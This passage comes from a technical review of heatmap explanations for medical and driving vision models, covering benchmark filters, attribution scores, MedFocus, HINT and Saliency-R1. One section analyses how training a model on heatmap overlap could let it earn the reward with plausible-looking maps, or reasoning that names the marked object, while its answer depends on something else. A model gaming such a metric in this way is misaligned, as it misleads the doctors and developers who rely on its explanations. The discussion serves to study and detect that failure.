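2. An image editor called RadEdit redraws the marked region without the finding, and the model changes its answer to no.
3. RadEdit redraws everything outside the marked region, once without the finding and once without any abnormality, and the model still answers yes both times.

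The model that recognises enlarged hearts by the hospital's label would fail the second filter, because it would still answer yes after an edit shrank the heart in the image. A model that changes its answer after any edit would fail the third.

In all, 1,880 samples passed with one-word answers and 2,060 with reasoning, which makes 3,940. That is about 5% of the 74,040 combinations of question, model and answer mode. The results for one-word answers on ImaGenome show how much the models differ:

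| Model | Wrong answer | Correct, but failed an editing filter | Passed all filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 15.3% | 81.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.6% | 37.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemma3-12B | 23.5% | 69.6% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 49.5% | 43.1% | 7.5% |
| MedGemma1.5-4B | 33.7% | 50.3% | 16.1% |
| MedGemma-4B | 42.1% | 38.0% | 19.9% |

Gemma3-4B gave the most correct answers, but the fewest of them passed the filters. A model that always answered yes would get every question right and pass the filters on none, so Gemma3-4B may tend to answer yes. Other work also suggests that medical models often answer without relying much on the image. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) found that when a similar image replaced the correct one, four models lost at most 6.5 percentage points on medical benchmarks but 48 to 61 points on general ones.

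However, a model can also fail the second filter because the edit left the finding visible. In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Gurram (2026) used a different editor to erase lesions from several types of medical image. Two trainee physicians still reported a finding in 54.7% of their readings of the erased images. Xiong and colleagues report no such check on their edits, so the middle column of the table may overstate how often the models ignored the marked region.

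### Scores of the existing methods

Xiong and colleagues tested 11 attribution methods on the samples that passed. The table shows the results for one-word answers as percentages. MedSAM is a program that outlines structures in medical images. Gradient-weighted attention multiplies attention weights by gradients.

| Method | ImaGenome IoU | ImaGenome precision | ImaGenome recall | VinDr-CXR IoU | PadChest-GR IoU |
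|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attention head | 15.87 | 48.17 | 19.12 | 6.93 | 14.33 |
| Rollout | 2.70 | 12.70 | 3.30 | 0.70 | 2.77 |
| LRP | 5.67 | 22.61 | 6.84 | 1.93 | 4.12 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.24 | 39.25 | 99.90 | 7.73 | 22.73 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.47 | 44.81 | 80.62 | 8.53 | 20.33 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 30.54 | 44.40 | 65.42 | 7.40 | 18.28 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.71 | 46.39 | 13.45 | 9.38 | 13.06 |
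| Prompting for boxes | 8.24 | 15.24 | 17.73 | 2.45 | 7.55 |
| Prompting for names, then MedSAM | 37.62 | 46.62 | 74.64 | 8.33 | 21.76 |
| Occlusion | 22.16 | 60.25 | 36.72 | 13.62 | 20.56 |
| RISE | 19.17 | 50.35 | 24.18 | 10.14 | 16.80 |

More than half of these samples come from the two MedGemma models, so the averages mostly reflect those two models. Many methods scored lower when the models reasoned first. For example, Grad-CAM++ fell from 30.54 to 23.70 on ImaGenome.

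### A box around the whole image

By IoU, gradient-weighted attention is the best existing method on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR. Its recall of 99.9% means that its boxes contain almost everything that people marked. When a highlighted area $H$ contains the whole marked region $R$, the two share the area $R$ and together cover the area $H$. This gives

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|R|}{|H|} = \text{precision}.$$

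On ImaGenome the two scores are nearly identical, 39.24 and 39.25. Recall was 100.00% on the other two datasets, where the findings lie in many places, so the boxes must cover almost the whole image. A box around the whole image contains no information about the model. Its precision is the share of the image that the marked region fills, which averages about 39% on ImaGenome, 23% on PadChest-GR and 8% on VinDr-CXR.

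A few bright patches can produce such a result because of how Xiong and colleagues turn heatmaps into boxes. They draw a rectangle around each connected group of patches, counting patches that touch only at a corner as connected. On a 16 by 16 grid, a diagonal line from corner to corner contains 16 of the 256 patches, but its rectangle covers the whole image. The choice of layer may also have contributed. For this method, Xiong and colleagues picked the layer with the highest average IoU on 144 other questions from PadChest-GR. On the PadChest-GR test samples, the whole-image box had a higher IoU than every other existing method, so selecting by IoU would favour a layer that produces such boxes.

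Precision is a fairer measure because it can be compared with chance. A randomly placed area would, on average, score the share of the image that is marked. Occlusion's precision was 60% on ImaGenome (chance is about 39%), 44% on PadChest-GR (chance is 23%) and 22% on VinDr-CXR (chance is 8%). Xiong and colleagues conclude that no existing method reliably identifies the evidence, but occlusion clearly does better than random placement. Part of its advantage could come from position, and they report no control for this, such as the centred box that Qiu used.

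They did test whether their fixed threshold put heatmaps at a disadvantage. For three methods, they chose a new threshold for each model on the same 144 questions. The table shows the average over all samples with one-word answers:

| Method | IoU, fixed threshold | IoU, tuned threshold | Recall, tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attention head | 14.0 | 25.3 | 70.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.2 | 26.4 | 75.5 |
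| Occlusion | 20.4 | 25.8 | 67.1 |

With the same weighting, the whole-image box, which carries no information, scores about 26.3. Tuning raised all three methods to roughly that level, mostly by enlarging the highlighted areas.

### How MedFocus works

Xiong and colleagues also propose MedFocus, a method that hides whole anatomical regions instead of small patches. It starts from 16 normal X-rays in ImaGenome on which the positions of 11 regions are known, including each lung, the heart and the collarbones. MedFocus picks the X-ray most similar to the patient's and transfers its regions to the patient's image.

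To do this it uses unbalanced optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move the brightness of one image so that it resembles another. Let $T_{ij}$ be the brightness moved from pixel $i$ of the reference to pixel $j$ of the patient's X-ray, and $C_{ij}$ the squared distance between the two positions. MedFocus looks for

$$T^* = \arg\min_{T \ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}T_{ij} + \lambda_1 D(T\mathbf{1}\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda_2 D(T^{\top}\mathbf{1}\,\|\,\mu_{\text{pat}}),$$

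where $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ and $\mu_{\text{pat}}$ are the brightness patterns of the two images. The function $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises a mismatch between the brightness moved and the brightness present. Ordinary optimal transport would not allow any mismatch. That would suit these images badly, because fluid around a lung adds white areas with no counterpart in a healthy chest.

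MedFocus then locates the heart in the patient's X-ray as the smallest set of pixels that receives 75% of the brightness moved from the heart in the reference. The edges of this set are rough, so MedFocus draws a rectangle around it and uses MedSAM to outline the structure inside.

Next, MedFocus blacks out the rectangle around each region in turn. It also blacks out four pairs, such as both lungs, which gives 15 altered images. The model does not write a new answer for them. MedFocus measures how much less likely each token $y_t$ of the original answer has become and adds up the falls in log-probability:

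$$\Delta_c = \sum_t \max\big(0,\ \log p(y_t \mid x) - \log p(y_t \mid x \text{ without region } c)\big).$$

Each probability also depends on the question and the preceding tokens. MedFocus uses the region or pair with the largest $\Delta_c$ as the explanation if its ratio $r_c = e^{-\Delta_c}$ is below 0.75. Otherwise, it highlights the whole image.

For an answer of one token, the ratio is the new probability divided by the old one, unless the probability rises. If "yes" has a probability of 0.9 on the original X-ray, three possible results for the most influential region are:

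| Probability with the region hidden | $\Delta_c$ | Ratio | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.50 | The region |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.67 | The region |
| 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.89 | The whole image |

In the second row, the model would still say yes. MedFocus can therefore name a region whose removal leaves the answer unchanged.

The same threshold is much easier to pass with a long answer. An answer of 100 tokens needs a total fall of only 0.29, or about 0.3% per token. The formula ignores rises in probability, so small random changes also add up. If half of the tokens become 1% less likely and the other half 1% more likely, $\Delta_c$ is about 0.50 and the ratio is about 0.61. Xiong and colleagues found that the fallback to the whole image became rare when models reasoned first, and suggest that reasoning makes models rely more consistently on anatomical evidence. The fallback could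 also have become rare because the answers were longer.

The auditing method in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) has a similar fallback. It alters the image region that belongs to a phrase in the model's answer, or the whole image if it finds no such region. Altering the whole image still tests whether the phrase depends on the image at all. When MedFocus's test finds no region that matters enough, however, MedFocus uses the whole image as the explanation. This fallback has an expected IoU of about 39% on ImaGenome, the same as the best rival, whereas a blank heatmap would score zero.

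### Does the shared region list explain the gain?

MedFocus had the highest IoU on all three datasets:

| Dataset | Whole-image box | Occlusion | MedFocus | Gain over best rival (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImaGenome | 39.24 | 22.16 | 54.28 | 15.04 |
| PadChest-GR | 22.73 | 20.56 | 33.02 | 10.29 |
| VinDr-CXR | 7.73 | 13.62 | 14.86 | 1.24 |

The ImaGenome result needs careful interpretation because the dataset's boxes mark anatomical locations, and findings have no boxes of their own (Wu, Agu and colleagues, 2021, *Chest ImaGenome Dataset for Clinical Reasoning*). An opacity in the right lung, for example, is marked with the box for the right lung. A program placed the boxes, and clinicians validated and corrected a subset covering 500 patients. Xiong and colleagues describe the boxes as expert annotations and may have used this subset, but they do not say so.

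MedFocus chooses from 11 of the same anatomical locations and copies their positions from ImaGenome's X-rays, so its box will closely match the reference box when it picks the correct location. Heatmaps lack this advantage, because even one that exactly marks a small opacity covers little of the reference box around the lung.

MedFocus also made the same selection most of the time. Of the 804 ImaGenome samples with one-word answers, 767 have marks on at least one lung. MedFocus selected the left lung in 75% of them and the right lung in 74%. The shares for all 11 regions add up to 178%, so most selections must have been pairs, and about 70% of all selections must have been the two lungs together.

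Another of the team's results lets us estimate how well a program would do if it always answered "both lungs". The team counted an explanation as two-sided if it covered at least a quarter of each lung. MedFocus found 87.8% of the samples with marks on both lungs, and 74.0% of its two-sided explanations were correct, for an F1 score of 80. If about 70% of its explanations were two-sided, then roughly 59% of the samples had marks on both lungs. The constant answer would then have a recall of 100%, a precision of 59% and an F1 score of about 74. This rough estimate is well above the scores of 63 for Grad-CAM and 50 for occlusion.

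The shared list cannot fully explain MedFocus's results, though. PadChest-GR does not use ImaGenome's anatomical boxes, yet MedFocus beat the whole-image box there by 45%, compared with 38% on ImaGenome. Large regions also suit PadChest-GR, whose marks are fairly large. On VinDr-CXR, where the marks are small, MedFocus was barely ahead of occlusion. Its precision was lower than occlusion's on both PadChest-GR (41% against 44%) and VinDr-CXR (16% against 22%), and only its higher recall gave it the better IoU. In one of Xiong and colleagues' examples, it highlighted lung-sized areas for a small nodule, and the list contains no smaller region that would fit.

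A seventh model, Lingshu-7B, showed the same pattern. MedFocus had an IoU of 64.8 on the model's ImaGenome samples, compared with 23.7 for occlusion, but occlusion was again more precise on the other two datasets.

The ablations show how much depends on the regions. In the first five rows, MedFocus uses different ways of finding the regions but always blacks out a rectangle. The scores are averages over all three datasets:

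| Regions | How MedFocus hides them | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport and MedSAM (standard) | Black rectangle | 37.9 |
| Optimal transport only | Black rectangle | 36.2 |
| MedSAM3 | Black rectangle | 33.5 |
| SAM3 | Black rectangle | 30.9 |
| RadZero | Black rectangle | 7.0 |
| Standard | Black area within the outline | 33.8 |
| Standard | RadEdit, within the outline | 32.7 |
| Standard | RadEdit, within the rectangle | 32.3 |

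When MedSAM3 outlined the regions without positions copied from ImaGenome, MedFocus still beat the whole-image box by about 7 points, compared with 12 for the standard version. Roughly 60% of the advantage therefore remains. The choice of regions matters more than the way of hiding them, since the worst choice lowers the score by 31 points and the worst way of hiding them lowers it by 6. However, these averages do not show the ImaGenome results separately, and the shared list should help most there.

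A more direct test would also give the other methods the list of 15 candidate areas. A program could add up a heatmap's scores inside each area, adjust for area size and report the area with the highest adjusted score. If Grad-CAM or occlusion then came close to MedFocus, the list would explain most of the gain.

### What the filters leave out

Every question concerns a finding that is present, so all the samples that passed are correct yes answers, and the test set contains no false alarms, missed findings or correct no answers. On PadChest-GR, Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed 83% of the findings when it answered in one word, so the results don't cover heatmaps for most of its answers. Xiong and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably define the correct explanation of a wrong answer. A marked region cannot provide that explanation, but an occlusion test can still show which parts of the image led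 to the error.

The filters also remove the cases where faithful and plausible heatmaps differ most. They exclude the model that reads the hospital's label and keep only samples in which the marked region influenced the answer. An explanation that looks right to a radiologist will therefore usually score well, even if the method that produced it barely depends on the model. The anatomical averages from the Hyderabad audit would be a useful control.

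Samples with large marked regions are more likely to pass. On ImaGenome, 28% of the original questions had marks in more than two anatomical regions, compared with 45% of the samples that passed. Xiong and colleagues cite this to show that the filters are not biased against evidence spread over several regions. But larger marks also favour methods that highlight large areas. The overlap between MedFocus and the marks was lowest for wrong answers, higher for correct answers that failed the edits, and highest for those that passed. Xiong and colleagues regard this rise as a sign that the filters work, but mark size may partly explain it, since larger marks would raise the overlap of a large box anyway.

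A sample can pass the filters even if the model also used something outside the marked region. For example, a model might answer yes only when the image shows both a large heart and the hospital's label. Shrinking the heart changes the answer, so the sample passes the second filter. Removing abnormalities from the background may leave the label untouched, in which case the sample also passes the third filter. A faithful heatmap would highlight both the heart and the label, which would lower its precision because the label is outside the marked region. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that a model may rely on cues outside the marks. They also note that the filters may exclude findings that depend on the whole image, such as the width of the heart relative to the chest.

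### Side effects of the editor

The filters are reliable only if the edits are good. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two problems with editing chest X-rays. Changing only the pixels inside a box often leaves visible seams at the box's border. An editing model also learns which things tend to occur together. Doctors treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, so a model told to remove the pneumothorax may remove the drain as well.

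RadEdit deals with the seams by letting the area outside the box change slightly. To protect objects such as drains, the user supplies a second mask of areas that must stay the same. Xiong and colleagues describe only the first mask. Without the second, an edit could change something outside the marked region that affects the answer.

Classifiers can use drains as a shortcut for detecting a pneumothorax. When Pérez-García and colleagues removed the pneumothorax from X-rays but kept the drain, a classifier still detected a pneumothorax. If RadEdit removed both, the same classifier would change its answer and pass the second filter. The test set would then wrongly record that the classifier had used the pneumothorax rather than the drain.

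The third filter offers some protection against artefacts, since the answer must stay the same after two edits of the background. But those edits differ from the first edit in shape, size and location. As a closer control, Gurram used the same program to make an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image, leaving the lesion intact. A second control edits a ring around the lesion. If the answer changes only when the lesion disappears, neither the editing traces nor their location can explain the change.

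### Interventions on both sides

MedGround-Bench keeps samples in which changing a region changes the answer, and MedFocus looks for regions whose removal makes the answer less likely. This similarity could favour MedFocus over methods based on attention or gradients. Selecting samples this way also removes cases that are difficult for interventions. For example, if either border of the heart is enough for a "yes" answer and people have marked only one, erasing that border doesn't change the answer, so the benchmark excludes the sample.

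Two results suggest that the similarity does not fully explain MedFocus's results. Occlusion and RISE also change the image, but their IoU was far below that of MedFocus on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR. MedFocus also did worse with RadEdit than with black rectangles, even though RadEdit had determined which samples passed. If sharing the same kind of intervention were decisive, MedFocus would more likely have done better with RadEdit.

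Covering a region with a black rectangle may change the model's answer because the anatomy is missing or because the picture looks strange. On a subset of the samples, Xiong and colleagues compared hiding the selected region with hiding an area of the same size on the opposite side of the image centre. The original answer had an average probability of 0.22 with the selected region hidden and 0.57 with the other area hidden. The difference is large, but some difference was inevitable because MedFocus had selected the region for having the greatest effect when hidden. The control also cannot work for MedFocus's most frequent choice, both lungs, because reflecting them through the image centre gives roughly the same region and leaves no separate area to compare.

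Samples that pass the filters are a better basis for calibration than unchecked marked regions, but few pass. At the pass rates for one-word answers on ImaGenome, 1,000 marked questions would yield about 160 usable ones for MedGemma1.5-4B and 30 for Gemma3-4B. A developer who used these samples to weight several attribution methods would still have to test the weights on the model's other answers, because the filters selected cases in which one marked region had a strong effect.

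## Training models to look at marked regions

Averaging heatmaps, weighting them and checking them against marked regions all leave the model unchanged. Another approach trains the model until its heatmap falls on the regions that people marked. In the hospital label example, this training might improve the model by basing its answer on the heart. Or it might only move the heatmap to the heart while the answer still depends on the label. Overlap with the marked region would rise in both cases.

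### HINT: ranking regions as people do

Models that answer questions about photographs often rely on the wording of the question. Such a model may answer "yellow" when asked about the colour of bananas, even if the bananas in the picture are green. In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) tried to correct this by tuning UpDn, a model that receives a photograph as a set of regions proposed by an object detector.

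HINT gives each region $r$ two scores. The human score comes from the question's attention map in VQA-HAT, the dataset on which Shen tested GLIMPSE. With $E_{\text{in}}$ and $E_{\text{out}}$ as the map's average values inside and outside the region, it is

$$s_r = \frac{E_{\text{in}}(r)}{E_{\text{in}}(r) + E_{\text{out}}(r)}.$$

The model's score $\alpha_r$ is the gradient of the correct answer's score $f$, summed over the numbers $P^r_i$ that describe the region:

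$$\alpha_r = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial P^r_i}.$$

The two scores have different scales, so HINT compares only their order. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of region pairs that the model and people rank in opposite orders. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{(r',r)\in\mathcal{S}} |\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_r| + \lambda L_{\text{task}},$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ penalises wrong answers and $\lambda$ is 10. Suppose people rate the bananas above the market stall behind them, but the model's scores are 0.2 for the bananas and 0.5 for the stall. This pair adds 0.3 to the loss. Once the bananas rank first, it adds nothing.

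The human maps covered only about 6% of the questions. Selvaraju and colleagues tested the model on VQA-CP, a dataset whose most common answers differ between training and test, so a model that relies on common answers does badly. Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 46.7% on VQA-CP and from 62.9% to 63.4% on the standard version of the dataset.

Applying the same ranking loss to UpDn's attention weights left accuracy on VQA-CP at 39.4%. An occlusion test suggests why, since attention had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with the effect of hiding each region, compared with 0.48 for the gradient scores. This test supports using gradients, but Selvaraju and colleagues do not report whether hiding the marked regions had a larger effect after training than before. They took the gain in accuracy as evidence that the model now relied on the right regions.

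### Random regions worked as well

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested that inference. They trained HINT and a related method, SCR, with the human scores, with reversed scores that favoured irrelevant regions, and with random scores. In one random version they drew new scores in every round of training. The table shows accuracy on VQA-CP and the rank correlation between the model's gradient scores and the human scores:

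| Regions favoured in training | HINT, test accuracy | SCR, test accuracy | HINT, training accuracy | HINT, correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original UpDn) | 40.1% | 40.1% | 84.0% | 0.01 |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% | 73.9% | 0.10 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% | 71.2% | 0.00 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 72.0% | 0.05 |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1% | 49.2% | 71.9% | 0.06 |

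Training on irrelevant or random regions raised test accuracy as much as training on relevant ones, and the differences were not statistically significant. The versions of HINT trained on relevant and random regions were both right or both wrong on about 91% of the questions.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation, meaning that the extra loss kept the model from fitting its training data too closely. "No" was the more common answer to yes-or-no questions in the training data, but "yes" was more common in the test data. A model that relies less on the training pattern therefore scores better, even if it makes no better use of the image. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose from 41.1% to 65.2% with relevant regions and to about 67% with random ones, while accuracy on other questions hardly changed.

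To check the explanation, the team stopped using the marked regions. For 1% of the training data, they added a penalty that pushed the model's score for every answer, including the correct one, towards zero. Test accuracy reached 48.9%.

HINT's formula may show how random regions can have this effect. If the random order changes every round, the model ranks each pair of regions wrongly about half the time, so the pair's expected loss is $\tfrac12|\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_r|$. The model can't learn a random order, but it can lower this loss by making its gradient scores more alike.

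The human markings weren't needed for the gain in accuracy, but they did affect the heatmaps, since training on relevant regions produced the highest correlation with human judgments. Even after that training, the most influential region was among the three that people rated highest for only 30% of the correct answers.

### A reply: the regions lacked the right content

Reich and Schultz (2024) argue in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* that earlier experiments gave such methods little chance to work because the object detector often misses or misidentifies objects. If the detector labels a cow as a horse, training the model to rely on that region does not help the model answer "cow". In GQA, a dataset that lists the objects relevant to each question, only 30% of the training questions came with all the relevant content.

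The usual way of matching markings to regions adds another error because it counts any region that overlaps the marked object as relevant. This gave an average of 5.4 relevant regions per question, which fell to 2.6 when Reich and Schultz also required the region's content to match.

They replaced the detector's usual output with readable descriptions of each object's name, properties and position, and added the missing information during training. The table gives accuracy on test questions that had all the relevant content and whose answer frequencies differed from those in training. AttAlign trains the attention weights, and VisFIS combines several training goals:

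| Method | Detector's output | Completed content, matched by position | Completed content, matched by position and content |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training goal | 55.9% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| HINT | 54.8% | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| AttAlign | 55.3% | 64.0% | 66.2% |
| VisFIS | 57.6% | 66.4% | 68.8% |

The last two columns provide partial evidence against the regularisation argument, because they differ only in how accurately the training identified the relevant objects. If the choice of regions didn't matter, the results should be equal. More accurate matching added 2.4 points for VisFIS but only 0.7 for HINT. Completing the content raised accuracy by 6.6 points even without any of these methods. A run with random regions would have been a stricter control.

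Reich and Schultz also used FPVG, a test that checks whether a model relies on the relevant objects when it answers. The methods improved this score more under the corrected conditions, except that HINT lowered it with LXMERT. On VQA-HAT, the source of HINT's human maps, the corrections brought no consistent benefit. Reich and Schultz point out that this dataset has sparser object labels and less clearly defined questions, so the result is hard to interpret.

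### Saliency-R1: rewarding the heatmap

Newer vision-language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) rewards such a model when its heatmap falls inside a marked box. Training requires a heatmap for every answer the model tries, so the heatmaps must be quick to compute.

Their map uses the fact that a transformer builds up each token's vector by addition. The final vector is the sum of the starting vector, the outputs of all attention heads and the outputs of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. As in the logit lens, the matrix $W_U$ turns this sum into word scores. Apart from a normalisation step, the direct contribution of image patch $p$ to word $k$ at text position $t$ is therefore

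$$c_p = \sum_{l,h} A^{(l,h)}_{tp}\,\big[W_U W_O^{(l,h)} v^{(l,h)}_p\big]_k,$$

where $W_O$ converts a head's output back to the length of the token vector. The model has already computed the attention weights $A$ and the value vectors $v$ while writing the answer, so the map needs no additional forward or backward pass. Only positive contributions count. On average, producing an answer and its map took 2.59 seconds, compared with 4.52 for a version of LRP adapted to transformers.

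The formula leaves out the feed-forward layers and any information that reaches the answer through other tokens. To include the written reasoning, Gong and colleagues replace the attention from answer token $a$ to patch $p$ with a sum over the reasoning tokens $r$:

$$\tilde A^{(l,h)}_{ap} = \sum_r A^{(l,h)}_{ar} A^{(l,h)}_{rp}.$$

This traces the route only roughly. Within a layer, the answer token attends to each reasoning token as it was before that layer, so it cannot yet receive the image information that the reasoning token picks up in the same layer.

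A response's reward is the sum of 1 point for a correct answer, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, 1 point for the required format, and the share of the heatmap's mass inside the box. For each question, the model writes eight responses, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Two correct responses in the right format with shares of 0.2 and 0.4 would earn 2.2 and 2.4, so training would favour the second.

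Gong and colleagues expect the reward to be low if the model bypasses its reasoning and takes the answer straight from the image. The formula doesn't ensure this, because a share does not depend on the total. Even if almost no image information passes through the reasoning, the share is 1 as long as all of that information comes from the box.

### Accuracy and overlap after training

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Gong and colleagues first trained it on about 273,000 examples of written reasoning and then applied the rewards on 8,080 questions with boxes. The table gives the average score on nine benchmarks and two measures of overlap on separate test questions:

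| Training | Average benchmark score | Heatmap mass in the box | Peak in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 19.3% | 24.5% |
| Reasoning examples | 66.0 | 23.7% | 29.0% |
| Examples, then accuracy and format rewards | 67.1 | 25.3% | 32.6% |
| Examples, then all three rewards | 68.6 | 30.1% | 38.6% |

The heatmap reward added 1.5 points to the average. More than half of this gain came from SalBench, where the model has to find the odd one out among similar objects. On the other eight benchmarks, the average gain was 0.8 points.

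The reward also raised overlap. However, the training directly rewarded the share of mass in the box, so the rise in that share mainly shows that the training met its objective. Over half of the total increase occurred without the heatmap reward. Gong and colleagues do not compare the shares with chance.

Given Shrestha and colleagues' result, the obvious control is to reward overlap with random or irrelevant boxes. Gong and colleagues don't report this control, and two of their other experiments make it more important. Training with only the heatmap reward, and no reward for correct answers, still gave a benchmark average of 68.0, higher than training with the accuracy and format rewards. Training with all three rewards but a map based on plain attention gave 67.8. The boxes may have taught the model where to find evidence, but the trained model also wrote shorter, less repetitive reasoning,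 which could account for part of the gain.

### When overlap becomes the target

When developers train a model to increase the overlap between its heatmap and the marked region, a high overlap score no longer shows that the model uses that region. The same problem arises when they tune the weights of a combined heatmap to raise a score, but training can raise it in more ways because it can change the model itself.

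An invented version of the hospital-label model shows how this could happen with Saliency-R1's map. The model answers "yes" if the total score is above 0.5. Patches on the heart add 4 to the score, but a feed-forward layer subtracts the same amount:

| X-ray | Heart patches | Feed-forward layer | Label patch | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | −4 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Heart covered | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
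| Label covered | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 | No |

The map omits the feed-forward layer, so it places 80% of its mass on the heart, even though only the label affects the answer. An occlusion test reveals this error, but comparing the map with a radiologist's outline would not, because the overlap would be high.

The published results don't show that Saliency-R1 learned such a trick, and its training makes this particular one less likely than HINT's would. HINT adjusts the model's weights directly to change the gradient scores. Saliency-R1 only makes high-scoring responses more likely, so the model can earn the reward more easily by writing reasoning that produces a better map. For example, it might name the marked object more often without using it to decide on the answer.

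Only tests on the trained model can show whether this happened. Gong and colleagues ran their deletion and insertion tests on the original Qwen2.5-VL-3B. With 5% of the pixels removed from COCO photographs, their map had a deletion score of 71.0, compared with 76.4 for the next-best method (lower is better). So the map was reasonably faithful before training, but training may have changed that. Their user study did include the trained model, but it measured plausibility. The 12 participants rated the trained model's maps 4.5 out of 5 and the original's 3.6.

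They did run one independent test on the trained model, adding noise either to the marked region or to the background. On the most plausible reading of their table, moderate noise had these effects on accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | Noise in the marked region | Noise in the background |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −10.0 | −6.9 |
| Saliency-R1 | −16.4 | −8.0 |

Noise in the marked region reduced Saliency-R1's accuracy much more than the original model's, which is evidence that the trained model relies more on that region. Gong and colleagues also claim that training made the model less sensitive to background noise, but its accuracy fell at least as much as the original's under every noise condition they report.

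The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the heatmap reward, because the original model had none of Saliency-R1's additional training. Repeating the test on the version trained with only the accuracy and format rewards would separate the heatmap reward's effect from that of the other training. The same-size control that Sadanandan and Behzadan used for CheXagent would also show whether the location matters.

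## Use in hospitals and vehicles

A developer, a doctor and a safety authority need different evidence before they can rely on the same heatmap.

- The developer is looking for faults. If a heatmap highlights the hospital's label, the developer can cover the label and run the model again. A false alarm costs only the time for this test, so even an unreliable heatmap can be useful if it reveals faults that the developer would otherwise miss.
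- The doctor has to decide about one patient, usually without being able to run such tests. The right evidence is an experiment in which doctors decide better with the heatmap than without it, including when the model is wrong.
- The authority wants proof of safety. A heatmap explains one output, while safety depends on how often the system fails across many cases and how much harm the failures do.

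### A heatmap on the dashboard

In *Towards Trustworthy and Explainable AI for Perception Models*, Beemelmanns, Sharifi and colleagues (2026) describe a research car at RWTH Aachen University that displays heatmaps on its dashboard in real time. They started from CMT, a transformer that draws three-dimensional boxes around objects on the road. CMT combines pictures from six cameras with distances from LiDAR, a laser scanner, but it takes no text, so it is not a vision-language model.

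In CMT, each possible object has a query vector that attends to the sensor tokens. The team makes a heatmap by aggregating attention within this single model. They drop the objects with low confidence, average the attention weights over 6 layers and 8 heads, and give each token its highest average weight across the remaining objects.

The team tested the heatmaps on nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes, by hiding more and more laser points and pixels. The table shows how well the detector still worked, summarised over all levels of hiding:

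| Order of hiding | Highest scores hidden first (lower is better) | Lowest scores hidden first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.19 | 52.47 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.34 | 60.45 |
| Attention, last layer only | 11.21 | 64.61 |
| Attention, maximum over layers | 12.89 | 65.52 |
| Attention, average over layers | 12.22 | 65.65 |

Attention did better than Grad-CAM in both tests. Averaging attention over the layers worked best in one test, and using the last layer alone worked best in the other. The differences between the attention maps are small and were reported without margins of error, so the choice of aggregation mattered little here.

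The test would also give a good score to a map that simply marked every object, because a detector can't find a car whose laser points and pixels are missing. Beemelmanns and colleagues compare their heatmaps with a random order but not with the known positions of the objects. Because the test covers the whole scene at once, it does not show whether the heatmap for a single box is right, for example when the detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there.

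The interface can also show each sensor's share of the attention. The full detector has 32,400 LiDAR tokens and 4,000 tokens per camera, so the LiDAR would receive 57% if attention were spread evenly across all tokens. A 57% share therefore does not indicate a preference for the LiDAR. The team does not report comparing these shares with the effect of switching a sensor off.

Other parts of the work are more directly relevant to safety. The detector produces an uncertainty estimate for each box, and the team adjusted its confidence scores to match how often its detections were correct. On scenes not used for the adjustment, the mismatch fell from 11.6 to 1.0. Training with whole sensors randomly switched off made the detector the most robust of six in tests with simulated fog, missing cameras and other disturbances.

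Beemelmanns and colleagues ran a simpler system in the car. They switched off the cameras, used two front-facing LiDARs and retrained the detector on their own recordings. The system took an average of 24.4 milliseconds per scene, which is fast enough for a live display. But they report no hiding test for the retrained detector, so the nuScenes results are only indirect evidence about the heatmaps on the dashboard. They acknowledge that their robustness results for combined sensors have not yet been confirmed in the car.

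They also report no experiment with drivers or operators, and no count of accidents, near misses or interventions. The prototype shows that such a display is feasible, but nobody has shown that it makes the car safer. Researchers could test this by staging detector failures and measuring whether operators notice them sooner with the display than without it.

### Which explanations doctors prefer

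For *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 intended users about AI diagnoses of chest X-rays. They describe all 33 as physicians, although 15% were medical students. Only 12% specialised in radiology.

The participants rated four explanation formats, four combinations of them and the absence of any explanation on a scale from 1 to 5. Completeness means that the explanation contains enough information to understand the diagnosis, and applicability means that the participant could use it in practice:

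| Explanation | Completeness | Applicability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.85 | 2.64 |
| Heatmap | 2.03 | 2.42 |
| Box | 2.91 | 3.55 |
| Written report | 3.24 | 3.36 |
| Chatbot | 2.76 | 2.76 |
| Heatmap and report | 2.91 | 2.88 |
| Heatmap and chatbot | 2.33 | 2.39 |
| Box and chatbot | 2.82 | 2.64 |
| Box and report | 3.91 | 3.88 |

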